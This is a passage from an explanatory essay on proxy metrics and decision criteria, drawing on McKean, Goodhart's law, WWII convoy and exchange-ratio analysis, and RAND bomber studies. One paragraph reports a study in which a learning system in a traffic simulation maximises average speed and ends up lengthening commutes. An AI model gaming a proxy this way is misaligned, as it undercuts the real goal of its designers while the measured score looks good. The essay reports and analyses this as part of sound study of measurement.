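# Proxy Metrics and Real Objectives in the Choice of Decision Criteria

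## Goals, criteria and proxies

A proxy metric is a quantity that someone measures and acts on in place of what they actually want. Doctors who want their patients to live longer monitor blood pressure. Governments that want prosperity track gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. Much of the time, the proxy and the goal improve together, and nobody thinks about the difference. The difference becomes a problem when someone has to choose between options and the one that scores best on the proxy does poorly on the goal. Military analysts, economists, medical researchers and builders of AI systems have all met this problem, and each group has its own terms for it.

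An objective, or goal, is what decision-makers want more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. A criterion is the rule they use to choose between options. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the criterion uses in place of the objective.

### Criteria as substitutes

Roland McKean was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In his lecture *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), he explained that decision-makers would ideally project the total profit, utility or welfare under each policy and choose the policy with the most. In real problems they cannot, so they use a more accessible measure and hope that it reflects what they care about. He therefore described criteria as "practical counterparts of, or substitutes for, the functions that we would like to maximize".

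McKean gives the example of a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to compare ways of delivering parts. Ideally it would compare expected profits. Failing that, its analysts might look for the most revenue at a given cost, the lowest cost for a given revenue, the most deliveries per month on a fixed budget, or the cheapest way to reach every customer within 48 hours. Each criterion is sensible, but they may favor different delivery methods. The cheapest 48-hour service may damage the parts or miss its deadline one week in five, and a customer who cares about that will buy elsewhere.

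McKean used "criterion" both for the rule and for the indicator the rule relies on, but it helps to distinguish them. "Take the system with the cheapest 48-hour delivery" is a criterion, the cost of 48-hour delivery is the proxy, and profit is the objective. Decision analysts make a similar distinction. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* lists five properties of a good measure: it should be direct, unambiguous, comprehensive, operational and understandable. A proxy is indirect by definition, so it lacks at least one of these properties.

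McKean illustrated how wrong a criterion can go with a story about a motorcycle policeman who chased a speeding car and judged his progress by whether the gap between them was closing. This had worked in every earlier chase. But one day the driver, who had fitted a faster engine, suddenly accelerated away. The policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was the matter.

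Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, argues that no general method exists for choosing criteria and that some subjective judgement always remains. He offers this as a conjecture that may be impossible to prove, and supports it with cases that he admits he did not pick at random. McKean's colleague Charles Hitch was less pessimistic. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), he conceded that analysts do not know how to find the best criterion, but wrote that in many cases they know enough to tell a good one from a very bad one.

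### Why the goal itself seldom decides

Choosing directly by the goal would be simpler, but often nobody can measure it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose designer cares about arrival time, passenger comfort and obedience to traffic law, among other things. Several of these are hard to measure reliably, and even with perfect measurements the designer would still have to decide how much discomfort a saved minute is worth. Evaluating people can involve a longer chain of proxies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that nobody can measure how good a scientist is, so institutions turn to the impact of the scientist's work, and since that is also hard to measure, they count citations.

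McKean thought that even profit, though measured in dollars, did not fully specify a firm's objective. Suppose one policy promises more profit this year and less next year, a second promises the reverse, and a third promises more in both years but with a greater risk of huge losses. The goal of maximising profit does not determine which policy is best. The managers would first have to state how they weigh risk and delay, and McKean doubted that anyone knew this weighting any better than we know a person's utility.

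Other goals can be measured, but only too late to guide the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* gives this as one reason why drug trials use surrogate endpoints, which are early stand-ins for outcomes, such as survival, that might take a very long time to study. Surrogates were the basis for 45 percent of the agency's new-drug approvals from 2010 to 2012. Similarly, an online business that shows two versions of its website to randomly chosen customers wants to know within weeks which version will make those customers spend more over the years. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, notes that the evidence that would confirm a proxy is the slow, noisy measurement the proxy is meant to replace.

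People also sometimes disagree about the goal. GDP has guided economic policy for decades, yet an economy can grow while safety and other parts of well-being get worse. In May 2026, an expert group proposed a dashboard to complement GDP, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026). The United Nations says the dashboard has 31 indicators and that the proposal has drawn differing views. Such disagreement is unsurprising, because 31 indicators can't be used to rank two policies until someone decides how much each one counts. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gives a small theorem about this difficulty, in which a planner must rank inputs on behalf of two computer systems. If two inputs have positive value for both systems, but one system gains more from the first input and the other from the second, then no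 single strict ranking is best for both systems at every budget. A government faces the same problem when two voters weigh growth and safety differently. A single proxy figure can hide their disagreement, but someone still has to choose between their priorities.

### Twenty options

Decision-makers use proxies, so they need a way to tell whether a given proxy is good enough. Correlation, the obvious check, is flawed. It is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A made-up example shows the problem with relying on it.

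In a simple example, a proxy scores twenty options from 1 to 20. The first nineteen scores match the options' worth by the objective, so option 7 is worth 7 and option 19 is worth 19, but option 20 is worth nothing.

This proxy is respectable by most summary measures. The scores average 10.5 and the true values average 9.5. The squared deviations from those averages sum to 665 for each, and the products of the paired deviations sum to 475, so the correlation is 475/665, or about 0.71. The proxy also correctly orders 171 of the 190 pairs among the twenty options (90%).

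But a decision-maker who takes the highest score takes option 20. Decision loss is the objective's value at the best available option minus its value at the option that the proxy picks. Here it is 19 − 0 = 19, the worst result that these twenty options allow. Drawing an option out of a hat would have brought in 9.5 on average. (McKean warned that some partial optimisations give worse results than flipping coins, and this is one.)

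A misleading proxy is one whose preferred option is materially worse, by the objective, than another available option. The difference must be material because few people would care about a small loss, such as the 0.1 that would have resulted if option 20 had been worth 18.9. The set of available options matters more. Without option 20, the same proxy has a correlation of 1 with the objective and no decision loss, so an analyst who had tested it on only the first nineteen options would have had good reason to trust it until someone thought of the twentieth.

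Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The goal is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When a learning system searches for the driving behaviour that gives the highest average speed, it finds behaviour for which this no longer holds, and commutes end up longer than under the ordinary driving it started from.

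### Why correlation is the wrong test

Correlation averages over all the options, but the decision-maker takes only one. Two proxies with very different consequences can also have the same correlation with the objective. Suppose the error in the example is reversed, so that options 1 to 19 still have accurate scores but option 20 is worth 20 and the proxy scores it 0. The mistake is still 20 points on one option, and the correlation is unchanged, but anyone who follows this proxy takes option 19 and loses only one point. A crude test on the original twenty options could give the best one a 1 and the rest a 0. It doesn't distinguish among the other nineteen, so its correlation with the objective is low, but anyone who follows it takes the best option and loses nothing.

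| Proxy | Correlation with the objective | Value of the option chosen | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates one worthless option by 20 | 0.71 | 0 | 19 |
| Underrates the best option by 20 | 0.71 | 19 | 1 |
| Marks the best option and nothing else | 0.38 | 19 | 0 |

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a general bound that explains the difference between the first two rows. When the proxy and the objective are in the same units, the decision loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the true value of the best option minus the highest proxy score, and the second is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. In the original example, the first term is 19 − 20 = −1 and the second is 20 − 0 = 20, so the bound is 19, which is exactly the loss. One good option with a fair score is enough to keep the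 first term small, but the second is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overrate any option, including those nobody has examined closely.

The natural fix is to compute the correlation only among the high-scoring options, since those are the ones that might be chosen. In the example, this gives a warning that the overall correlation did not. The correlation is about −0.05 among the ten highest-scoring options and −0.6 among the top five.

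El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out when this happens in general, for a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. The answer depends largely on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the correlation can reach zero quickly or turn negative, so that higher scores tend to go with worse options. For errors of this second kind and an overall correlation of 0.99, their rough rule is to select no more tightly than the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. Under their approximation for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to select down to about one option in fifty billion. A high correlation can therefore be good enough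 for someone who has grounds, other than the correlation itself, to believe that very large errors are sufficiently rare.

A method that gives less biased estimates can also rank proxies less accurately. Provenzano, at the online retailer Zalando, used records of 262 past experiments to simulate how well various methods choose among candidate proxies. One method gave almost unbiased estimates of how closely each candidate tracked the goal, but it ordered pairs of candidates correctly about ten percentage points less often than a simpler method that did not remove the bias.

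Two recent papers on computing replace correlation with versions of decision loss. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) deals with developers who test datasets on small, cheap models before they train a large one. It defines "top-k decision regret" as the gap between the best dataset and the best one the developers find by trying the small models' k top-ranked datasets on the large model. This measure gives the proxy credit for putting a good option on the shortlist, even if the proxy doesn't rank it first. In the example of the twenty options, a decision-maker who properly examines the two with the highest scores finds option 19, and the loss drops from 19 to zero.

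The other version applies when people take several options at once. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* shows that each wrong inclusion lowers the total value by at least the smallest gap in value between an option wrongly left out and one wrongly included. Suppose the decision-maker in the example can take five options. The proxy selects options 16 to 20, which are worth 70 points together, when options 15 to 19 would have been worth 85. This one mistake loses 15 points because option 15 is worth 15 and option 20 is worth 0. If option 20 were worth 14, the same mistake would lose 1 point.

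### Four sources of divergence

The scores in the example give no hint of why option 20 is worthless. In practice the cause matters a good deal, because a correction for one cause may do nothing about another. Four come up again and again:

- The proxy omits part of the goal, as when a navy judges its convoy screens by how few submarines get through, a test on which, as Hitch observed, it could do best by keeping all its ships in harbour.
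- The criterion combines gains and costs in the wrong form, for instance as a ratio where, on McKean's account, the decision-maker should want gains minus costs.
- People or opponents respond to the proxy, and change their behaviour in ways that improve the number without improving the thing it stood for (the best-known statement of this is Goodhart's law).
- Selection favours the proxy's errors, since whoever takes the highest of many imperfect scores will tend to take one that is too high, an effect that Buckman and colleagues discuss under the name of the optimizer's curse.

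## Exchange ratios and other wartime measures, 1941–1946

Operations research began in the Second World War, when the British and American armed forces brought in scientists to study how the forces used their existing equipment. The physicist Philip Morse and the chemist George Kimball belonged to the US Navy's group and later described its methods in a textbook, *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951). They used the term "measure of effectiveness" for a number that shows how well an operation does its job, and they thought that choosing the right measure was often the most important decision in an analysis.

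These measures could be rough. In Morse and Kimball's experience, a wrong tactic or a badly trained crew often made an operation only a third or a tenth as effective as it could be, so an estimate within a factor of three of the truth was enough to find the fault.

One of their measures was the sweep rate, the area of sea that a searching aircraft effectively covers in an hour:

sweep rate = (contacts × area searched) / (enemy craft present × hours of searching)

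An anti-submarine aircraft flew at about 150 knots, and its crew could see a surfaced submarine about 10 miles away on either side, so in theory it could sweep 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000 square miles an hour. In two of the three regions that Morse and Kimball compare, aircraft swept about 300. In the third they swept about 100. Crews there flew a great many hours, but they spent three-quarters of them close to shore, where an hour's search found a tenth as many submarines as an hour far out to sea. They spent less than 1 percent of their hours far out.

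The planners had missed the higher rate of contacts per hour offshore because they looked at total contacts, and most contacts came from close to shore because most of the aircraft flew there. Morse and Kimball remark that an officer relying on these totals might have sent even more aircraft inshore. When the planners moved some of the flying farther out, the submarines there became warier and contacts per hour fell, but the rate was still about three times as high as inshore. However, making contacts was only part of the patrols' purpose, and the other considerations favoured flying near the coast.

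### Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of the ships, but guns were expensive and other units needed them. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 percent of attacks. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth installing.

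Analysts settled the argument by changing the measure. The guns were meant to keep the ship afloat, so the analysts compared how often ships sank when they fired at attacking aircraft and when they had no gun or did not use it. *OR in the Atlantic*, on the naval-history site Naval Gazing, reports that level bombing attacks sank 25 percent of the ships that did not fire and 10 percent of those that did. Dive-bombing attacks gave similar results. Gunfire seldom destroyed the aircraft, but it spoiled the pilot's aim. If the whole difference was due to the guns, they saved 15 ships in every hundred attacks while shooting down about four aircraft.

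Nobody chose at random which ships would fire, so the difference in losses may not have been due to the guns. Some ships may have held their fire because the aircraft surprised them or the first bombs had already disabled the gunners, and these ships were more likely to sink anyway. Ships with guns may also have been newer, faster or better escorted. And if pilots turned away from armed ships to attack unarmed ones, the guns put the unarmed ships at greater risk, which a comparison of attacks could not reveal. Morse and Kimball warn elsewhere in the book that naive statistics can go seriously wrong on data from uncontrolled operations, but they don't discuss these possibilities for the guns.

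They reckoned that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by a factor of more than two. The observed factor was 2.5, which leaves a fairly thin margin. If the armed ships would have sunk 20 percent of the time without gunfire, instead of 25 percent, the factor would have been exactly two. The guns very probably helped, since the same pattern appeared in two kinds of attack and there was an obvious mechanism, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The number of aircraft shot down was a poor measure because it did not count bombs that missed because of the guns.

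American submarine captains in the Pacific made the opposite kind of mistake, treating a harmless increase in aircraft contacts as a sign of danger. They saw more Japanese aircraft when their early-warning radar was on, and many concluded that the aircraft were homing in on its signals. In one area, submarines made 86 aircraft contacts per hundred days with radar in use and 61 without it. In another, the figures were 67 and 51. But the radar could detect aircraft at 1.4 times the distance of a human lookout, so a submarine using it should have made about 1.4 times as many contacts even if the signals attracted no aircraft. The observed ratios were 1.4 and 1.3. After the war the Americans learned that the Japanese high command had vetoed a proposal to fit the receivers needed to home in on the radar.

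### The exchange ratio

The exchange ratio is enemy losses divided by own losses. Morse and Kimball, who call it the "exchange rate", used it to estimate the losses an operation would bring, so that commanders could weigh them against the operation's other benefits. The ratio was about 10 for US fighters against Japanese fighters in the Pacific in 1943–44.

Several things besides the American aircraft contributed to this ratio. American pilots had trained for longer, and they usually fought in groups of two or three while Japanese pilots fought singly. A Royal Air Force (RAF) study found that experience mattered too, with a pilot's chance of being shot down falling by a factor of about three between his first combat and his sixth. Morse and Kimball could not tell how much each factor contributed.

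Numbers alone can also change the ratio, as a model by Frederick Lanchester from the First World War shows. Suppose two forces have equally good weapons and every combatant can fire at every opponent. Each side then loses men at a rate proportional to the size of the other side:

dm/dt = −gn and dn/dt = −gm

Here m and n are the sizes of the two forces and g is the intensity of the fighting. It follows that m² − n² stays constant during the battle. If 1,000 men meet 1,000, they destroy each other and the exchange ratio is 1. If the 1,000 can catch 500 of the enemy alone, they wipe them out and have √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 men left. They have lost 134 men and killed 500, an exchange ratio of about 3.7 with the same weapons. (In the Pacific air battles the ratio hardly varied with the number of aircraft, which suggests that they were closer to a series of duels, where this effect disappears.)

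### Convoys against submarines

The book's most influential use of the exchange ratio concerns convoys, groups of merchant ships escorted by warships. German submarines, or U-boats, attacked them in packs. Morse and Kimball sorted the attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942 by convoy size, number of U-boats and number of escorts.

The number of merchant ships sunk per attack did not depend on the size of the convoy. It rose in proportion to the number of U-boats and fell roughly in proportion to the number of escorts. The number of U-boats sunk per attack rose in proportion to both. With a and b as constants:

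merchant ships sunk per attack = a × U-boats / escorts

U-boats sunk per attack = b × U-boats × escorts

exchange ratio = (b/a) × escorts²

The number of U-boats cancels out of the exchange ratio. Extra escorts both save merchant ships and sink U-boats, so doubling the escorts quadruples the ratio. These relations are approximate and fail at the extremes. The effect of escorts on merchant losses is the least certain, because attacks on well-escorted convoys also tended to differ in the number of U-boats.

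A made-up example shows why this favoured large convoys. Suppose ten U-boats attack a convoy of 40 ships with five escorts, sink four ships and lose one U-boat. If the same happens to a second convoy, the Allies lose eight ships out of 80 and the Germans lose two U-boats. Now suppose the two convoys sail as one, with 80 ships and ten escorts, and an attack by ten U-boats sinks two ships and costs two U-boats. The exchange ratio, U-boats lost per ship sunk, rises from 0.25 to 1. The Germans lose the same number of U-boats, but the Allies lose a quarter as many ships. The extra escorts halve the losses per attack, and facing one attack instead of two halves the total again. This assumes that a large convoy attracts no more attacks than a small one, and Naval Gazing reports that analysts found it only very slightly easier to spot.

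The correct criterion for choosing convoy size was the percentage lost of all the ships that crossed the ocean. Morse and Kimball note that someone who looked only at ships sunk per attack might "thoughtlessly conclude" that large convoys did not help, since an attack sank as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one.

The authorities enlarged the convoys, and the gain was greater than the analysts had predicted. As the exchange ratio rose, attacks on North Atlantic convoys were no longer worthwhile for the Germans, and the U-boats went elsewhere. The best argument for calculating the ratio is probably that it helps to predict when an opponent will give up. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to convoy size. Watts attributes the Allied victory mainly to code-breaking and to larger and better-equipped anti-submarine forces.

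### Attacks that never happen and cargo that arrives late

An exchange ratio compares the two sides' losses when they meet, but does not measure how often they meet. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications* (1954) estimated that timely decrypts of Allied messages about doubled the rate of U-boat contact with convoys. If contacts double and nothing else changes, both sides lose twice as many vessels and the exchange ratio stays the same, though the Allies are much worse off.

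It also excludes cargo. Larger convoys were generally slower and put more strain on ports, so they might have carried less to Britain even while losing fewer ships. Morse and Kimball say the analysts needed some knowledge of how ships behaved in port and in convoy to satisfy themselves that these effects would not cancel the benefit.

Which convoy size delivers more can depend on the period considered. Suppose larger convoys cut losses from 4 percent of ships per voyage to 2 percent but make every voyage 5 percent longer, and nobody replaces the ships that sink. For the first three voyages or so, the smaller, faster convoys deliver slightly more in total. From about the fourth, the larger convoys are ahead, because more of their ships are still afloat. A commander who needs supplies for an offensive next month might reasonably choose differently from one planning for next year. The Naval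 Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a study, presented a few years after the war, that compared delivery rates as well as loss rates for ships sailing in convoy and alone in British waters. Its author thought the subject had been neglected until then.

### A common unit

Exchange ratios are little help in choosing between operations that do different kinds of damage, so analysts looked for a common unit for the results. A British study of damage to cruisers counted the months that each ship was out of service. It counted a sunk cruiser as 36 months, about the time needed to build a replacement. Bombs caused more than half of the casualties, but a torpedo casualty meant the loss of about three times as many cruiser-months as a bomb casualty. Most of the cruisers sunk by bombs had suffered underwater damage from near misses. The study concluded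 that new cruisers needed better underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the waterline.

The unit for aircraft in the U-boat war was merchant ships saved per hundred sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Morse and Kimball give estimates for the RAF's operations around Britain in the last six months of 1942.

| Use of the aircraft | Basis of the estimate | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
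|---|---|---|
| Escorting threatened convoys | Losses with and without air escort | About 30 |
| Escorting all convoys | Convoys were under threat a tenth of the time | About 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | Half a U-boat sunk and one U-boat month of delay per 100 sorties | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 15 U-boat months lost to damage from 1,100 sorties | About 1 |

The estimate for bombing converts U-boats' lost time at sea into ships saved. The raids sank no U-boats in port, but damage to the repair facilities kept U-boats from sea for a total of about 15 months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the 1,100 sorties saved about 12 ships, or about one per hundred sorties.

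The estimate for the Bay of Biscay is less secure, because it depends on how many ships the Allies saved by sinking a U-boat. Morse and Kimball first put this at eight, since a U-boat sank 0.8 ships a month and lasted about ten months on patrol. They then used the six months the Germans needed to train a new crew, and estimated about six ships. At the same monthly rate, however, six months gives 4.8 ships, which would reduce the Bay figure to about 3.2.

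*Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, eds., 1946), the Navy's statistical history of the campaign, raises a further difficulty. Its second part, *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, points out that a submarine is likely to be about halfway through its career when it is sunk, so sinking it saves only half the ships counted in its lifetime total. That would cut eight ships to four and put the Bay patrols at about 2.8, slightly below routine escort. Whether to make this correction depends on how a U-boat's risk of being lost changed over its career. If the risk was the same every month, a U-boat that had survived for five months could expect to last as many more months as a new one, and the figure of eight was right.

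So Bay patrols and routine escort ranked almost equally. This would have mattered little to Morse and Kimball, who advised treating unlike tactics as equally good unless their results differed by a factor of about three. The advantage of protecting threatened convoys was far larger than that. They suggested giving this job to the first few aircraft available and sending some of any further aircraft to the Bay. The figure of thirty ships per hundred sorties applied only while some threatened convoys lacked air cover. Bombers borrowed from other missions could not do escort work, so they might still be useful for attacking the bases.

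The estimates were also specific to those six months. Sternhell and Thorndike conclude from the whole campaign that new weapons and countermeasures kept overturning earlier findings, and they urge caution in predicting future submarine warfare from past results.

### Nets that worked and did not pay

Anti-torpedo nets, which hung from booms along a ship's sides, show how a device can perform as promised and still be a bad purchase. The nets could stop about 85 percent of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20 percent of their air-driven ones. U-boats carried the two kinds in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so the nets stopped 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 percent of the torpedoes that hit them. Because the nets covered only three-quarters of the ship, they stopped 44 percent of the torpedoes that would otherwise have struck it.

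This looked like a strong argument for fitting nets to every merchant ship, and the Allies had fitted about 600 before they had enough experience to check it. By then U-boats had torpedoed 25 of these ships. Ten were using their nets, twelve were not, and nobody knew about the other three. Morse and Kimball estimate that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. The programme's initial cost was about twice that, before counting maintenance, extra fuel and lost time, so the analysts recommended fitting no more nets.

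The 44 percent figure applies only to ships under torpedo attack. Only about 4 percent of the fitted ships were ever attacked this way, so the Allies paid for hundreds of nets that never had a torpedo to stop. If the crews of the twelve ships with unused nets had used them, the savings might have roughly doubled and covered the initial cost, though not the running costs.

### What anti-submarine warfare was for

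By the Second World War, some people had doubted for decades that the goal of anti-submarine warfare was to sink submarines. Thomas Edison, who advised the US Navy during the First World War, concluded that sinking them was only one way of saving merchant ships, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*. However, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Escort Convoy Still Only Way* describes an "offensive school" in Britain early in the Second World War that thought the best defence was to hunt submarines down and destroy them.

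*Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, the Navy's own history, agreed with Edison. It states that the aim "is not simply the destruction of unfriendly submarines" but to secure the use of the oceans that military operations require. Patrols that drive U-boats away from busy shipping lanes are valuable even if they sink almost none, but they would score very low on a criterion based on sinkings.

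The Allies paid most attention to the tonnage of merchant shipping they lost each month. This measure was closer to the goal, but it left out new ships. Watts reports that losses to U-boats peaked in November 1942 at nearly 730,000 tons, and that the Allies feared a shortage of shipping would delay the invasion of Europe. Yet in the first four months of 1943 they lost 264 ships in all theatres, while American yards alone built 546.

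Watts's figures for the North Atlantic convoys can be used to compare the exchange ratio with the share of ships that got through. He gives merchant ships lost per U-boat sunk, the inverse of Morse and Kimball's ratio, so the table shows both ratios.

| 1943 | Merchant ships in convoys | Merchant ships sunk | U-boats sunk | Merchant ships lost per U-boat | Exchange ratio | Share of merchant ships not sunk |
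|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 529 | 20 | 14 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 96.2% |
| March | 687 | 58 | 11 | 5.27 | 0.19 | 91.6% |
| April | 658 | 16 | 12 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 97.6% |
| May | 922 | 19 | 35 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 97.9% |

(The exact numbers are open to dispute. From January to May, Watts counts 131 merchant ships sunk out of 3,257, while another historian he cites counts 118 sunk.)

March was almost four times worse than February by the exchange ratio. But many more ships sailed in March, and 629 escaped sinking, compared with 509 in February. March was better if the goal was to get supplies to Britain that month.

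The ratio was more informative in May. It more than doubled from April, while the share of merchant ships that escaped sinking rose only from 97.6 to 97.9 percent. On 26 May Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspended the campaign against North Atlantic shipping because he could not sustain the losses.

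## RAND's criterion problem and the case against ratios, 1950–1964

Wartime analysts advised on operations already under way and could soon see whether their advice had worked. RAND had a harder job after the war. The US Air Force wanted to know which bombs and bombers to buy, and Watts points out that the Air Force would have to live with its choices for 10 to 15 years or longer, with no combat to show whether the analysts were right.

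Some of them hoped that mathematics would settle such questions. Warren Weaver, who had headed the US government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the war, wanted a general theory of "military worth", by which he meant the largest excess of return over cost. Edwin Paxson, who had worked for the panel, led a RAND team that tried to apply this idea to a single atomic attack on Soviet industry. The team's report, Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis (R-173), came out in March 1950 and covered at least 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers.

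### The turboprop bomber

Paxson's team assumed a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed sum of money to buy and run a bomber force for four years. They asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the first strike, and used three measures:

- damage for a fixed cost, regardless of losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

A turboprop, an aircraft whose turbine engine drives a propeller, beat the more expensive jets on all three measures. On the first two measures the best bomber weighed about 107,000 pounds, and on the third about 170,000. The difference is probably because dividing by pounds lost penalises a heavy bomber, while dividing by crews lost does not.

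The Air Force, which had already ordered jets, rejected the advice. Staff at its Air University objected that the study assumed small budgets, and that jets would be more efficient if there was more money. After the Korean War began, the defence budget rose from the $14.3 billion President Truman had proposed for the 1950 fiscal year to over $47 billion for 1951 and over $60 billion for 1952. The staff also objected that the study counted only one strike, and so left out the missions a surviving bomber could still fly.

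A made-up example shows how the number of strikes can change which bomber destroys more targets. Suppose the same money buys 10 jets or 15 turboprops, each bomber destroys one target per strike, and 20 percent of the jets but 60 percent of the turboprops fail to return from each strike. The turboprops have destroyed more targets after one strike (15 to 10) and after two (21 to 18). After three, the jets are ahead by 24.4 to 23.4, and about five jets and one turboprop remain.

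Neither objection concerns ratios. The first of the three measures held cost fixed, so ranking bombers by damage per dollar gave the same order as ranking them by damage. The same 107,000-pound turboprop came first on that measure and on damage per pound lost. The assumptions about the budget and the war are more likely to be at fault.

The two measures based on losses were also weak because losses were very hard to predict. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade calculated that an interceptor in a good position would shoot down a bomber 60 percent of the time. Interceptors in similar positions during the Second World War had done so 2 percent of the time. Multiplying every bomber's losses by thirty would not change the ranking, but an error that was larger for slow bombers than for fast ones could reverse it.

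Watts thinks the Air Force was right, and cites the long career of the B-52, the jet it chose as its long-range bomber. When he wrote, 76 of the 102 aircraft of the last model, built in 1961 and 1962, were still in the active inventory. This is good evidence that the B-52 was useful, but weaker evidence about the question R-173 addressed, which was how much damage the Air Force could do in one strike in the 1950s for a given sum.

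### Output per unit of input

In January 1951 six RAND economists, including Charles Hitch, Armen Alchian and Andrew Marshall, set out the general problem in *What Is the Best System?* (D-860). Watts quotes its main claim, that maximising some physical output per unit of some physical input "will normally result in the selection of an economically inefficient system". The economists gave two reasons for this.

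One problem with ratios of output to input is that diminishing returns make them highest when the force is very small. If other inputs stay the same, repeatedly doubling one input seldom keeps doubling the output. The first bombers take the easiest targets, and later ones achieve less for the same effort.

For example, suppose that a force costing x billion dollars destroys 10√x targets, and that destroying a target is worth $1 billion.

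| Cost of the force ($ billion) | Targets destroyed | Targets per $ billion | Value of targets minus cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The best force costs $25 billion. At that size, spending another billion dollars would destroy about one more target, which is worth the extra billion. (The gain, 10√x − x, is largest where 5/√x = 1.) But the number of targets destroyed per billion dollars keeps rising as the force shrinks. A $10 million force would destroy one target, a rate of 100 per billion, and would be nearly useless.

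The economists also object to such ratios because an operation almost always uses several scarce inputs, and a ratio that includes only one treats the rest as free. Suppose two plans each destroy 100 targets. The first loses 1,000 tons of aircraft and has $1 billion in other costs. The second loses 500 tons but has $2 billion in other costs, because it needs more escorts and longer routes. The second plan destroys twice as many targets per ton of aircraft lost. Leaving aside the crews, it is better only if the 500 tons of aircraft it saves are worth more than the extra $1 billion, or $1,000 a pound. A 100,000-pound bomber would have to be worth more than $100 million, when the whole defence budget was about $14 billion.

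Dividing by total cost solves this second problem, because total cost includes the escorts and fuel as well as the aircraft, but it doesn't address diminishing returns.

### Ten targets or two hundred

In *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, ed., 1964), a book of RAND lectures meant mainly for decision-makers, McKean gave an example that used total cost. One bombing system, already on hand and fairly simple to maintain, would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion, and another would destroy 200 for $50 billion.

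The small system destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the large one only 4. McKean still rejected the small system, which he said "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively" (quoted by Watts). He also thought the ratio of targets to cost would probably favour old weapons in general.

A better comparison looks at what the extra money buys. The large system destroys 190 more targets for another $49 billion, an incremental ratio of about 3.9 targets per billion dollars. Each extra target therefore costs about $0.26 billion. If v is the value of destroying a target, in billions of dollars, the large system is better when

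200v − 50 > 10v − 1, which means v > 49/190 ≈ 0.26

If each target is worth $0.2 billion, the small system is worth $1 billion more than it costs and the large one $10 billion less. If each is worth $0.3 billion, the small system is worth $2 billion more than it costs and the large one $10 billion more.

So the figures alone do not show that the large system is better, and McKean did not put a value on a target. His remark about losing a war inexpensively suggests he thought a target's value might depend on how many are destroyed. If destroying 10 targets is too little to deter or defeat an enemy, those 10 may be worth almost nothing, while 200 may be worth a great deal. In that case no single value per target is right, and the decision-maker has to value each total as a whole.

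### When a ratio is safe

A ratio gives the right answer when one of its two parts is fixed. If every option costs $50 billion, the option that destroys the most targets per dollar also destroys the most targets. If every option destroys 200 targets, the one that destroys the most per dollar is the cheapest.

Someone still has to fix the budget or the objective at a sensible level. With $1 billion to spend, the Air Force can afford only McKean's small system. If it must destroy 200 targets, it needs the large one unless it can build more copies of the small one. Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) lists choosing the wrong size of gain or cost as a separate error. The Air University staff made a similar complaint about R-173, whose fixed budget they thought was too low.

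A ratio is also safe when an organisation can repeat the best option as often as it likes, with the same cost and result each time. Fifty copies of the small system would destroy 500 targets for $50 billion, compared with the large system's 200. Twenty copies would match the large system for $20 billion.

But weapons rarely work like this. McKean's small system is cheap partly because it already exists, and a second copy might cost much more. If the 19 further copies needed to destroy 200 targets cost more than about $2.6 billion each, the large system is cheaper. The copies would also have to find different targets, and the later ones would face harder targets or a better-prepared defence.

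If gains and costs are both in dollars, a ratio of gains to costs above 1 shows that an option is worth more than it costs. But the ratio can't show which of two such options is better, since an option that turns $1 into $3 has a higher ratio than one that turns $1 billion into $2 billion.

### Gains minus costs

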